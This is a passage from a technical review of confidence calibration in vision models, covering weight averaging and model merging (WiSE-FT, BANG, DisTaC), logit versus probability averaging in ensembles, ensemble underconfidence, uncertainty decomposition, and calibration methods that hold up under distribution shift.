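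If A and B share a cue, both the averaged weights and the averaged features contain it twice, so it counts four times as much as a cue that only one model uses. Averaging the outputs would make it count twice as much. The extra emphasis helps if the shared cues are mostly reliable. Lin and colleagues think this is why averaging weights often beats averaging outputs under shift, but they call the idea that models mostly share reliable cues a conjecture.

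### Overconfidence in a fine-tuned CLIP

The toy case assumes that one model is much more confident than the other. To see whether this holds in practice, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a medium-sized CLIP on ImageNet and compared average confidence with accuracy. The pre-trained model was well calibrated, but the fine-tuned model was overconfident, particularly on the shifted datasets. On ImageNet-A, its average confidence was above 0.7 and its accuracy was 0.37.

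Temperature scaling on ImageNet brought the fine-tuned model's confidence close to its accuracy on that dataset, but on ImageNet-A its average confidence was still above 0.6 while its accuracy was below 0.4. This failure is to be expected when the temperature is fitted on easier images.

When the pre-trained model classifies a picture correctly and the overconfident fine-tuned model does not, the fine-tuned model seems to dominate the average. For each picture, Lin and colleagues subtracted the highest probability of any wrong class from the probability of the true class. On the pictures that only the pre-trained model got right, the fine-tuned model's negative difference was larger in magnitude, on average, than the pre-trained model's positive one. On ImageNet-R, among pictures that exactly one of the two models got right, the merged model got fewer right than the better of the two did.

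### Making the fine-tuned model less confident first

Lin and colleagues propose BANG (balanced averaging), which uses label smoothing, mixup or both to limit the model's confidence during fine-tuning, then averages weights as WiSE-FT does. Label smoothing replaces the target of 1 for the true class with a smaller number, such as 0.9, and spreads the rest over the other classes. Mixup trains on blends of two pictures, with their labels blended in the same proportions.

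With label smoothing, the loss doesn't keep falling as the gap between the true class's logit and the others grows. With ten classes and a target of 0.9 for the true class, each other class has a target of about 0.011. The loss is lowest when the true class's logit is about 4.4 above the others, and a wider gap increases it.

The table gives accuracies in percent for the medium-sized CLIP.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | Five shifted sets, average |
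|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 68.3 | 49.8 | 58.1 |
| Fine-tuned | 81.3 | 36.7 | 53.8 |
| Fine-tuned with label smoothing and mixup | 82.9 | 43.6 | 56.6 |
| WiSE-FT | 81.7 | 52.2 | 63.0 |
| BANG with label smoothing and mixup | 81.6 | 58.2 | 64.9 |

BANG scored 1.9 points higher than WiSE-FT on the shifted test sets and almost the same on ImageNet. About 60% of that gain came from ImageNet-A, where the ordinary fine-tuned model was very overconfident. This fits the explanation based on logit scale.

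But BANG also starts with a better fine-tuned model. Label smoothing and mixup together raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy by 2.8 points on the shifted sets and by 6.9 points on ImageNet-A, more than the merged model gained in either case. The better fine-tuned model alone might therefore explain the result. Label smoothing without mixup gives a cleaner comparison, because it raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy by only 0.5 points and the merged model's by 0.9. This effect is small, and changing the colours of the training images, which did not reduce overconfidence, raised both accuracies by 0.4 points.

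The number of mistakes that merging corrected is better evidence. With WiSE-FT, the merged model corrected the fine-tuned model's mistakes on an average of 10.6% of the images in the shifted sets, counting only images that the pre-trained model got right. With BANG, the average was 13.4%, even though BANG's fine-tuned model was more accurate and so probably left fewer mistakes to correct.

### A rescaling test that doesn't isolate scale

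To separate calibration from better ingredients, Lin and colleagues went back to the ordinary fine-tuned model and tried to shrink its contribution directly. They did this first for the final layer and then for the whole network:

| Merged model | Five shifted sets, average |
|---|---|
| WiSE-FT | 63.0 |
| Smaller share for the fine-tuned final layer only | 63.0 |
| Smaller share for the whole fine-tuned network | 64.1 |
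| BANG | 64.9 |

Correcting only the final layer made no difference. Lin and colleagues explain this with their toy case, where the features are also too large, so the averaged features remain weighted towards the overconfident model. Correcting the whole network recovered more than half of BANG's gain, and they conclude that WiSE-FT benefits from better calibration.

The experiment doesn't fully support this conclusion. The paper describes the change as dividing the fine-tuned weights by a number, but its formula for the whole network is $(1-\alpha)\theta_0 + \alpha\theta_1$, which is WiSE-FT with a different mixing weight. Lin and colleagues tried α = 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 and chose the best value separately for each shifted set.

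In the toy case, lowering α corrects the scale. With λ² = 5, an α of about 0.31 makes the two models count equally again, because 0.31 × 2.24 ≈ 0.69. In a real network, a lower α also undoes part of what the model learned in fine-tuning. That would help on ImageNet-A because the pre-trained model is more accurate there (49.8% against 36.7%). Even a perfectly calibrated fine-tuned model should get a smaller share if it is the less accurate of the two.

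Choosing the best of four values of α also favours the rescaled model, because α = 0.5 was among them and the result therefore could not be worse than WiSE-FT on any set. In Wortsman and colleagues' results for a larger CLIP model, the single α that did best on the test results raised average accuracy under shift from 76.9% to 77.4%, and choosing α separately for each set would have given about 77.6%. The rescaling test's gain of 1.1 points is larger, but it comes from a different model, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of scale. A better test would fix α on separate data and change the fine-tuned model's confidence without changing its accuracy.

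CLIP also fits the toy case imperfectly because it normalises its features, so a factor that multiplied all of them would cancel out before the final layer. If the fine-tuned network dominates the average, this must be largely because of how its parameters changed inside the encoder, which a single λ can only roughly summarise.

### When the pre-trained model is the more confident one

A pre-trained model can be more confident than its fine-tuned version under distribution shift. Wortsman and colleagues studied fine-tuning that changes only CLIP's final layer, in which case averaging the weights is the same as averaging the logits. They measured confidence as the gap between the largest and second-largest logits. The fine-tuned model had the larger average gap on ImageNet, but the pre-trained model had the larger one under distribution shift.

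When the pre-trained and fine-tuned models disagreed, the merged model agreed with the pre-trained one more often on the shifted sets other than ImageNet-V2, which closely resembles ImageNet. Each model therefore had more influence on the kind of data it was better at.

These results don't contradict those of Lin and colleagues, who fine-tuned the whole network. Doing so lowers accuracy more under shift. In Wortsman and colleagues' runs, accuracy on the shifted sets was 72.6% after fine-tuning only the final layer and 68.6% after fine-tuning the whole network. The measures also differ, because a probability depends on all the classes, while the logit gap depends only on the closest competing class. The evidence for a harmful mismatch in scale is therefore strongest for models whose whole network was fine-tuned.

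### Evidence that overconfident models merge better

Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025), in *DISTAC*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about confidence. They merged eight CLIP models, each fine-tuned for a different task: recognising cars, textures, traffic signs, handwritten digits, house numbers, general scenes, and two kinds of satellite or aerial image. Each model's task vector is its fine-tuned parameters minus the pre-trained ones. Task arithmetic, the simplest merging method, adds a multiple of each task vector to the pre-trained parameters. WiSE-FT with α = 0.5 adds half of one task vector.

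They then trained one of the eight source models with a learning rate ten times as high, which made its task vector five to seven times as long. In a separate set of runs, they trained all eight with label smoothing of 0.1. The table gives the merged model's average accuracy, in percent, over the eight tasks. TIES and TSVM are more elaborate merging methods designed to reduce interference between tasks.

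| Merging method | Ordinary models | One long task vector | Label smoothing in all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 70.4 | 63.6 | 51.0 |
| TIES | 74.0 | 59.1 | 54.5 |
| TSVM | 83.3 | 72.2 | 60.7 |

The long task vector hurt all three methods, which is consistent with Lin and colleagues' warning about imbalance. Yoshida and colleagues explain that task vectors are usually close to perpendicular, so if one is five times as long as another, their sum has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the long one and only 0.20 with the short one. The merged model therefore moves almost entirely in the direction of one task. Models can differ in how far their parameters moved without differing in confidence.

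With task arithmetic, mixup lowered the merged model's score to 52.3%, and label smoothing lowered it to 51.0%, barely above the 47.3% of the pre-trained CLIP. But label smoothing left the separate models about as good as before (89.8% on average, against 89.9%). BANG uses both techniques to improve an averaged model.

Yoshida and colleagues also varied the strength of the smoothing. The source models were strongly overconfident without it, well calibrated at 0.01, and underconfident at 0.1. The merged model's accuracy fell steadily as the smoothing got stronger, so merging well-calibrated models gave a less accurate result than merging overconfident ones. They recommend merging overconfident models and then correcting the merged model's confidence.

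A remedy called DisTaC raises the confidence of the source models before merging. It trains a copy of each model to reproduce the original's probabilities on unlabelled images, dividing the copy's logits by a temperature of 10 and the original's by 1. To match the original, the gaps between the copy's logits have to become about ten times as wide. With the temperature back at 1, the copy is much more confident than the original and about as accurate. For source models trained with label smoothing, DisTaC raised the merged model's accuracy from 51.0% to 63.6% with task arithmetic and from 60.7% to 81.5% with TSVM. With Iso-CTS, another merging method, accuracy fell from 72.5% to 69.0%.

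This experiment comes closer to isolating confidence than the rescaling test did, because it raises confidence while keeping each source model's accuracy. It still changes more than the scale of the logits. Multiplying a model's final logits by a constant would leave its encoder's task vector unchanged and would not improve the merge. DisTaC has to change the encoder's parameters, and how they change could matter as much as the resulting confidence.

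Yoshida and colleagues also argue theoretically that a calibration penalty shifts each task vector in a direction that may not lower the ordinary log loss. When several of these vectors are added, the shifts can combine to raise the loss. The proof shows only that this can happen for some tasks and some mixing weights, and it assumes small task vectors and a weak penalty. It is no reason to expect a drop of 20 points.

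### Do different tasks explain the conflict?

The two studies use averaging for different purposes. In WiSE-FT, both averaged models classify the same images into the same classes, and each contributes useful information. For the medium-sized CLIP, the pre-trained model is more accurate than the fine-tuned one on the shifted datasets (58.1% against 53.8%), so very wide logit gaps in the fine-tuned model block the pre-trained model's corrections, which would often be right.

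In the eight-task merge, only one model was fine-tuned on traffic signs, so for a picture of a sign, the other seven task vectors mostly add interference. If they raise the logit of a wrong sign by 2, the merged model still answers correctly when the source model's logit gap was 5, but not when it was 1. The test pictures were also similar to the training data, and the source models were right on about 90% of them, so preserving their answers nearly always helped.

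In both settings, a wide logit gap makes a model's answer hard to change, which is harmful when the other model could correct a mistake and useful when the others contribute noise. The studies also differ in that Lin and colleagues worry about one model having a larger scale than the other, whereas Yoshida and colleagues lowered the confidence of all eight models together, which creates no obvious imbalance.

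This explanation is plausible, but neither study tested it. A direct test would take one set of models, fine-tuned with and without label smoothing, and merge them with a model for the same task and, separately, with models for other tasks. The existing experiments also differ in how many models they merge, whether they average the final layer, and whether the test images are familiar or shifted, and any of these differences could contribute.

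One result also suggests that different tasks can't be the whole explanation. When Yoshida and colleagues merged language models fine-tuned for four different tasks, the low-confidence source models sometimes merged better than the ordinary ones. With TIES and RoBERTa-base, for example, using low-confidence source models raised the merged score from 60.9 to 65.4.

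## Can an ensemble's confidence be trusted when its members are scaled differently?

An output ensemble can average its members' logits or their probabilities. Under both rules, the result depends on each member's scale.

### How one member's scale can change the ensemble's answer

Suppose three members sort a picture into one of two classes. Two of them favour class 1 by a logit gap of 2, and the third favours class 2 by a gap of s. Averaging the logits gives class 1 a lead of (2 + 2 − s)/3, so class 2 wins once s exceeds 4. If the probabilities are averaged instead, the first two members each give class 1 a probability of 0.881, and the third can't give it less than zero. Class 1 therefore still wins, with an average probability of at least 2 × 0.881 / 3 = 0.587, however large s becomes.

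| Gap s of the third member | Its confidence in class 2 | Class 1, averaging logits | Class 1, averaging probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.677 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.417 | 0.589 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.119 | 0.587 |

The third member predicts class 2 in every row. Multiplying its logits by 5 doesn't change its predictions, but does change the ensemble's prediction under logit averaging.

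Averaging probabilities limits each of M members to a share of 1/M, but an overconfident member can still decide the prediction. Suppose there are three members and two classes, and two members favour class 1 by a logit gap of 0.5. Together they contribute 0.415 to the average probability of class 1, so a third member that is very confident in class 2 can outweigh them. *The Relative Performance of Ensemble Methods with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), which compared averaging probabilities with averaging logits, warned that plain averaging is sensitive to an overconfident member. Adding a constant to all of one member's logits is harmless under both rules, as *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) points out.

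Scaling every member's logits by the same factor β can still change which class probability averaging picks. For example, if three members have logit gaps (class 1 minus class 2) of 1, 1 and −2.5, the average gap is −0.17, so logit averaging picks class 2 at every β. Probability averaging gives class 1 a probability of 0.489 at β = 0.5, 0.513 at β = 1 and 0.662 at β = 5, so its pick changes from class 2 to class 1. At a very small β, the softmax is almost linear, so averaging probabilities picks the same class as averaging logits. At a very large β, each member puts nearly all its probability on one class, so the average becomes a majority vote.

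Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025) note in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* that, for this reason, any temperature applied before averaging probabilities can change the ensemble's predicted class, whereas one applied afterwards can't. The effect is usually tiny when the members are alike. In *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, Wu and Gales (2021) gave each member its own temperature, and the accuracy of a Wide ResNet ensemble on CIFAR-100 fell from 83.45% to 83.41%.

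### When adding logits is the right rule

Adding the members' logits is the same as multiplying their probabilities and rescaling the products to sum to 1. Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022) prove in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift* that no other way of combining two members' outputs has a lower error rate if the classes are equally common, both members are calibrated, and their outputs are independent once the true class is known.

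The argument uses Bayes' rule and extends to more members. Suppose three such members each give class 1 a probability of 0.7, or odds of 7 to 3. Because their evidence is independent, the odds multiply to 343 to 27, so the right probability is 0.927. Averaging the logits or the probabilities gives only 0.7. Summing the logits picks the same class as averaging them, but the summed logits are three times as large.

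Calibration matters when an ensemble sums its members' logits because it puts them on the same scale. If training multiplies one member's logits by a large enough number, the sum makes the same predictions as that member alone. Multiplying both members' logits by the same number doesn't change the sum's predictions.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on 14 datasets by pairing a standard model with a robust one, which was more accurate under shift but usually less accurate on familiar data. For ImageNet, they paired a fine-tuned CLIP with the original CLIP as the robust model. They chose a temperature for each model so that its average confidence on familiar data equaled its accuracy there, then averaged the two models' probabilities.

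| Model | Familiar data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.6% | 64.3% |
| Robust | 86.9% | 74.6% |
| Average of unscaled probabilities | 89.4% | 73.1% |
| Average of calibrated probabilities | 90.0% | 74.7% |

A temperature doesn't change any member's predictions, so the gain of 1.6 points under shift must come from the relative scale of the members' logits. Choosing the members' weights to maximise accuracy on familiar data did worse, at 72.1% under shift, because it favoured the model that was better on that data.

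The benefit of calibration varied a lot between datasets. It was largest on DomainNet, where the models were trained on sketches and tested on photographs. Accuracy there rose from 75.7% to 84.4% for averaged logits and from 78.7% to 86.1% for averaged probabilities. On ImageNet-R, where the standard model was only 52.4% accurate, averaging probabilities helped even without calibration, reaching 77.5% against 73.1% for logits. On wildlife photographs from new cameras, averaging uncalibrated logits did slightly better than averaging uncalibrated probabilities (66.2% against 65.3%).

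Even after the correction, the members were not calibrated under shift. Their average ECE rose from 1.6% to 11.3% for the standard models and from 2.3% to 6.8% for the robust ones. The ensemble can still predict the best class because this only requires the members' logits to be scaled correctly relative to each other. If the shift weakens both members' evidence by the same factor, both sets of logits are too large by that factor, and their sum is still highest for the best class. If the standard model's cues are missing, its logits are near zero and the robust model determines the prediction.

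The method fails when a cue is reversed, because the standard model's logits then point to the wrong class. Kumar and colleagues prove that in that case the ensemble's accuracy lies between those of its members. Three of their 14 datasets have reversed cues, such as land birds pictured over water. On those three, the averages above imply that the ensemble was about 75% accurate, the robust models 83% and the standard ones 61%. On the other 11, the ensemble averaged 74.5% and the robust models 72.3%.

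### What newer tests of the two rules found

Members that differ only in their random starting weights usually have similar scales, so calibration has little difference to remove. *Diversifying Deep Ensembles* (2023) found similar logit distributions across its ensemble members on CIFAR-100. The choice of rule matters more when members differ in design or inputs.

*Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) combined sound-only networks with picture-only networks on CREMA-D, a set of clips of actors expressing emotions. Averaging logits was the most accurate rule at every ensemble size from two to eight. Averaging unscaled probabilities was the least accurate, and averaging probabilities after fitting one temperature for the sound networks and another for the picture networks was in between.

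Kumar and colleagues found the opposite on DomainNet and ImageNet-R. A likely reason is that sound and pictures carry fairly separate evidence about an emotion, which is close to the condition under which adding logits is the best rule. The sound and picture networks may also have had compatible scales already. In Kumar and colleagues' pairs, by contrast, one member had often lost its reliable cues but kept large logits.

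*HEDGE* (2026), a system of five models for detecting AI-generated images, averages logits for another reason. Softmax turns logit gaps of 5 and 15 into probabilities of 0.993 and 0.9999997, so averaging probabilities loses almost all of the difference between them. Keeping that difference is useful only if the larger gap reflects stronger evidence. If it reflects longer training, averaging logits also preserves the inflated confidence.

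Averaging logits during training can produce members with the wrong scale. *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art* (2026) trained networks to decode speech from brain recordings, applying the loss to the average logits of several recordings. On single recordings, these networks had an ECE between 0.058 and 0.899, depending on the task, while networks trained on one recording at a time had an ECE below 0.16.

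Most of this overconfidence arises because logit gaps from independent recordings should be added, but the network averages them. If ten recordings each justify a gap of 0.3, together they justify a gap of 3. The average reaches 3 only if the network gives each recording a gap of 3, which is ten times too large. Its confidence on one recording is then 0.95 when it should be 0.57. The networks' accuracy on single recordings was still equal or better on two tasks, including the one with the worst ECE.

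### Why calibrated members make an underconfident ensemble

When an ensemble averages probabilities, its confidence can't exceed the average confidence of its members, because each member gives the ensemble's predicted class at most the probability it gives its own top class. The ensemble's confidence equals that average only if all members predict the same class. The ensemble is also usually more accurate than its members, because their mistakes partly cancel.

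Suppose three members sort pictures into two equally common classes. Each is always 70% confident, is right 70% of the time, and makes its mistakes independently of the others.

| Members' answers | Share of pictures | Ensemble's confidence | Ensemble's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 37% | 0.700 | 0.927 |
| Two against one | 63% | 0.567 | 0.700 |
| All pictures | 100% | 0.616 | 0.784 |

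Every member is perfectly calibrated, but the ensemble is underconfident by 17 points. Multiplying the averaged logits by 3 would correct this exactly, for the reason given above. Members of real ensembles share training data and many of their mistakes, so the right factor is usually smaller.

Wu and Gales proved that if the members' average confidence equals their average accuracy, and the same holds for the ensemble, the ensemble can't be more accurate than its average member. So if averaging calibrated members raises accuracy above their average, the ensemble's raw confidence must be too low. Averaging does preserve a weaker property. If each member's average probability for every class matches how common that class is, the ensemble's does too. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) makes the general point that averaging can destroy calibration even when every member is perfectly calibrated.

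Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, worked out the size of the effect for two classes. They take a model's Brier score and subtract the score it would get if its probabilities were exactly right. The result, DC, is zero for a calibrated model and negative for an underconfident one. For M members with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_M$ and average $\bar p$,

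$$\text{DC}(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \text{DC}(p_m) - \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{m,n}\mathbb{E}\left[(p_m - p_n)^2\right]$$

The last term is the average squared difference between members, so the ensemble loses more confidence the more its members disagree. In the example, the members' DC is zero, and the ensemble's is 0.188 − 0.232, or −0.045 when computed from the unrounded values.

Rahaman and Thiery then trained ResNets on CIFAR-100 and compared several orders of averaging and temperature scaling.

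| Predictions | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks, unscaled | 70.8% | 9.8% | 1.17 |
| Average of the unscaled networks | 78.4% | 5.9% | 0.782 |
| Single networks, each with its own temperature | 70.8% | 2.1% | 1.07 |
| Average of the scaled networks | 78.4% | 13.2% | 0.859 |
| Average of the unscaled networks, then one temperature | 78.4% | 3.4% | 0.770 |

Calibrating the members more than doubled the ensemble's ECE. The inequality makes much of this increase unavoidable. The scaled networks' ECE of 2.1% means their average confidence was at most 72.9%, so the ensemble's was too. Since the ensemble's accuracy was 78.4%, its ECE had to be at least 5.5%. The ensemble of unscaled networks was better calibrated because their overconfidence partly offset the confidence lost by averaging. This may be why many early studies concluded that averaging improves calibration.

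Most of the underconfidence appears with the first few members. For networks trained with mixup on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the ECE was 7.3% for one network, 12.4% for four and 13.9% for fifteen. The Brier score improved from 0.464 to 0.432 over the same range, so the larger ensembles gave better predictions overall despite their worse calibration.

Wu and Gales also found, with three kinds of network on CIFAR-100, that the best temperature for the ensemble was always lower than the best temperature for its members. Applying one temperature after averaging reduced the ECE from 11.55% to 2.19% for LeNet, a small early design, but only from 1.58% to 1.56% for DenseNet-121, probably because the DenseNet members' overconfidence happened to cancel the effect of averaging.

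Fredsgaard and Schmidt tested the idea on images, molecules, tables and news articles, using ensembles of four or eight networks. On CIFAR-10, fitting a temperature to each member improved the members' ECE but worsened the ensemble's. A single temperature fitted to the ensemble's loss improved the ECE on three of the four tasks but could worsen it on the molecules.

They also stopped training based on the ensemble's loss rather than each member's, so the members trained for longer. On their own, the members generally had worse calibration and higher log loss, but the ensemble had lower error and lower log loss on every task. Fitting a temperature afterwards added no significant benefit. Overconfident members can therefore make a better ensemble, if someone checks the ensemble's calibration.

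### Why losing confidence can help under shift

Suppose a shift lowers the accuracy of the three 70%-confident members to 55%, while their confidence stays the same and their mistakes stay independent. Each member is now overconfident by 15 points. The ensemble's accuracy is 57.5%, and its average confidence falls to 60.1% because the members disagree more often. The ensemble is overconfident by less than 3 points, whereas it was underconfident by 17 points on the familiar data.

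The benefit depends on the members disagreeing and being overconfident after the shift. If the shift misleads all three in the same way, so that they always agree, the ensemble has the same confidence and accuracy as one member.

In Rahaman and Thiery's test on noisy CIFAR-10 images, mixup training had left the networks underconfident, and averaging them raised the ECE from 6.6% to 15.1%, even though accuracy rose from 59.4% to 64.6%. Applying one temperature after averaging reduced the ECE to 1.7%. With more typical members, the underconfidence that averaging adds can offset the overconfidence that shift causes, which may be why Roschewitz and colleagues found that calibrating before averaging works better under shift than calibrating afterwards.

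### Disagreement depends on the scale too

Ensembles also provide a way to split uncertainty into two parts. A blurred picture may leave every member unsure, which is data uncertainty (the literature calls it aleatoric). Or each member may be sure of a different class, which is model disagreement and usually serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty that comes from not knowing the right model. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) defines the epistemic part as the fall in uncertainty about the label from learning which model is right. In terms of entropy,

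$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m) + D$$

where $H(\bar p)$ is the entropy of the averaged probabilities, the first term on the right is the members' average entropy, and D is the disagreement.

If two members have the logits [1, 0] and [0, 1], their averaged probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5 at every β, so the total uncertainty is always 0.693 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms). At β = 1, the members' average entropy is 0.582 and the disagreement is 0.111. At β = 5, the average entropy is 0.040 and the disagreement is 0.653. The predictions are the same at both scales, but a reader would attribute most of the uncertainty to the data at β = 1 and to the models at β = 5.

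Changing the scale can also reverse which input looks more contested. Here two members with logit gaps of 1 and −1 on input A have gaps of 1 and 5 on input B:

| Scale factor β | Disagreement on A | Disagreement on B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.030 | 0.070 |
| 1 | 0.111 | 0.090 |
| 5 | 0.653 | 0.002 |

A system that sends the most disputed inputs to a person would send B at β = 0.5 and A at β = 1. Both members choose the same class on B, so scaling up their logits eventually makes their probabilities almost identical. Both parts of the uncertainty are then close to zero, even if that class is wrong. Dadalto, Romanelli and colleagues (2023), in *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection*, similarly object to using entropy for single models because it is very low for overconfident predictions even when they are wrong.

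Variance has the same weakness. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), which applies ensembles to El Niño forecasts, measures disagreement as the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over the classes. This equals the members' average Brier score minus the ensemble's. For two members with logits [1, 0] and [0, 1], this variance rises from 0.107 at β = 1 to 0.487 at β = 5. The ensemble's Brier score, summed over both classes, stays at 0.5 while the members' average rises from 0.607 to 0.987, so the ensemble's apparent benefit grows only because its members get worse.

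Temperature scaling before measuring disagreement removes any excess scale the members share, but one temperature can't correctly set both data uncertainty and the disagreement between members. *JUCAL* (2026) therefore fits two constants, a temperature for the members and a separate correction for their disagreement. It describes the temperature as mainly adjusting data uncertainty. That matches input B, where most of the uncertainty at β = 1 is within the individual members' predictions, but on input A the same temperature moves uncertainty from one part to the other.

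Rahaman and Thiery's test on pictures from outside the training classes shows how a change of scale can look like better detection. They measured how much higher the median entropy was for these pictures than for familiar ones. The difference was 0.359 for the plain ensemble and 0.521 after they fitted a temperature to the averaged probabilities. The best temperature was below 1 in all their experiments, and a temperature below 1 lowers the entropy of confident predictions more than that of nearly even ones. The wider difference therefore doesn't establish that the ensemble ranked the pictures by entropy any better.

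Two papers from 2026 question whether disagreement, even when well scaled, measures what its users want. *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (2026) does not treat disagreement between separately trained detectors as a calibrated probability of error, because the detectors are not random draws from a distribution over plausible models.

For networks that fit a fixed training set exactly, *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) derives a formula in which disagreement is only the leftover effect of the random starting weights, multiplied by a number that depends on a training setting. The measured disagreement can therefore be too large or too small by any factor. In practice, networks stop training before they fit the data exactly, so the formula describes an extreme case. A temperature fitted to the ensemble's probabilities would not reveal the error, because log loss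 depends on the averaged probabilities and not on how much of their uncertainty comes from disagreement.

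## Which corrections hold up under shift?

A temperature fitted on unshifted data gives a foggy photograph the same confidence as a clear one with the same logits. A correction needs additional information to do better under shift. Researchers have taken it from the network's features, images unrelated to the task, changes to training, and an earlier version of the same model.

### A separate temperature for each input

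Dividing one input's logits by its own positive temperature keeps its predicted class, just as a shared temperature does. Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, set this temperature by how unusual the input looks to the network. Their method, density-aware calibration (DAC), stores the features of the training pictures at several layers. For a new picture x, it finds the distance $s_l$ from x to its k-th nearest training picture at each layer $l$ (k is 50 for CIFAR-10), and divides the logits by

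$$S(x) = w_0 + \sum_l w_l\, s_l$$

The weights come from ordinary held-out data. The layer weights can't be negative, so a greater distance never raises the confidence. With one layer, $w_0 = 0.2$ and $w_1 = 2$, a clear photograph at distance 0.4 gets a temperature of $0.2 + 2 \times 0.4 = 1$, and a logit gap of 3 between two classes gives a confidence of 0.953. A foggy photograph at distance 0.9 gets a temperature of $0.2 + 2 \times 0.9 = 2$, and the same gap gives a confidence of 0.818.

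Tomani and colleagues apply DAC before another correction. The table gives the ECE in percent, averaged over clean images and five strengths of artificial corruption.

| Network | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | DAC, then temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 on CIFAR-100 | 34.4 | 11.5 | 6.5 |
| DenseNet-169 on ImageNet | 13.3 | 6.6 | 4.8 |
| Vision Transformer on ImageNet | 3.8 | 4.2 | 3.8 |

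DAC put its largest weights on a few hidden layers and never on the logits. This suggests that the hidden layers contain evidence that an input is unfamiliar, and that the logits have lost this evidence. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) applies the same idea to 3D object detection, and limits the density signal so that extreme inputs don't get an excessive correction.

DAC can work only if the shift moves the features. In the satellite networks that Lehmann and colleagues tested, clouds reduced accuracy sharply but changed the features little, so a distance-based temperature would probably change little too. Lehmann and colleagues also tried a Gaussian process as the classifier, which typically becomes less certain far from its training examples. Under heavy cloud, it roughly halved the overconfidence at similar accuracy, but the remaining overconfidence was still large.

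Kim and Kwon (2024), in *Uncertainty Calibration with Energy Based Instance-wise Scaling in the Wild Dataset*, need only the logits. They compute the energy of each input,

$$F(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

The negative energy is close to the largest logit. It is 2.55 for the dog photograph's logits of 2, 1 and 1, and 10.01 for logits of 10, 5 and 5. Kim and Kwon fit one bell curve to the energies of correct predictions and another to those of wrong ones. The temperature for x is

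$$T(x) = T_0 - \theta_1 P_{\text{correct}}(F(x)) + \theta_2 P_{\text{wrong}}(F(x))$$

where $T_0$ is the ordinary fitted temperature, the $P$ terms are the heights of the two curves, and $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are fitted numbers.

Suppose the negative energies centre on 10 for correct predictions and 6 for wrong ones, both with a standard deviation of 2, and that $T_0 = 1.5$ and $\theta_1 = \theta_2 = 3$. Two inputs each have a two-class logit gap of 3, so ordinary temperature scaling with $T_0$ gives both a confidence of 0.881. If their negative energies are 10 and 6, the energy method gives them temperatures of 0.98 and 2.02, and confidences of 0.955 and 0.816. Inputs with the same logit gap can have different energies because adding a constant to every logit changes the energy but not the softmax probabilities.

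The formula works poorly for inputs that lie far from both curves. An input with a negative energy of 0 is the strangest of the three, but it gets a temperature of 1.51, almost the ordinary one. Kim and Kwon partly guard against this by adding unrelated pictures, such as house numbers or textures, to the wrong predictions, which should widen their curve. They used 100 such pictures alongside 5,000 from CIFAR-10, and 3,500 alongside 12,500 from ImageNet.

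On clean and artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the energy method reduced a DenseNet-201's average ECE from 12.9% to 4.5%, while temperature scaling reduced it to 9.3%. The improvement on ImageNet was much smaller, from 7.0% to 4.9%, compared with 5.5% for temperature scaling. Adding DAC to the energy method lowered ECE on corrupted CIFAR-100 from 11.9% to 9.0% but raised it on corrupted CIFAR-10 from 6.0% to 7.8%. Both methods react to unusual inputs, so combining them can overcorrect.

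The comparison with temperature scaling was also uneven, because only the energy method had unrelated pictures to learn from.

### A test on natural shifts

Roschewitz and colleagues removed that advantage by giving the same unrelated pictures to the simpler methods. They also replaced artificial corruptions with shifts that occur in practice, on eight tasks:

| Task | Classes | What changes in the shifted test data |
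|---|---|---|
| Living17, photographs | 17 | The subgroups that make up each class |
| Entity30, photographs | 30 | The subgroups that make up each class |
| CameLyon, tissue slides | 2 | The hospital and its staining |
| CXR, chest X-rays | 2 | Scanner, patients and disease frequency |
| RETINA, eye disease grades | 5 | Equipment, country and disease frequency |
| EMBED, breast density | 4 | The scanner |
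| iCam, wildlife photographs | 182 | Location and species frequency |
| DomainNet | 345 | Photographs become paintings, sketches, clip art and other images |

One study compared ten corrections applied after training, using 420 models. These included six network designs trained from random weights and four or five pretrained networks per task. Each model used one of five training losses.

Under shift, the corrections that used unrelated pictures were the best on every dataset, by both ECE and Brier score. Plain temperature scaling with these pictures was at least as good as the energy method, and when both used them, the differences between corrections were not statistically significant. Much of the energy method's advantage over ordinary temperature scaling therefore probably came from the extra pictures. DAC helped substantially on EMBED, worsened calibration for some corrections on CameLyon,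 and changed little on Living17, CXR and Entity30.

The unrelated pictures were the same set of textures for every task, including the medical ones. Roschewitz and colleagues recommend adding about one for every ten familiar calibration pictures. The best ratio varied between datasets, but for most corrections and datasets, no other ratio improved calibration on familiar or shifted data without worsening it on the other.

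### Why pictures of textures can help

A texture has no correct class among, say, grades of eye disease. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore give it a target probability of 1/C for each of the C classes. They mix these pictures with the labelled ones and fit one temperature by minimising

$$-\sum_{\text{familiar}} \log p_y(x;T) \;-\; \sum_{\text{unrelated}} \frac{1}{C}\sum_k \log p_k(x;T)$$

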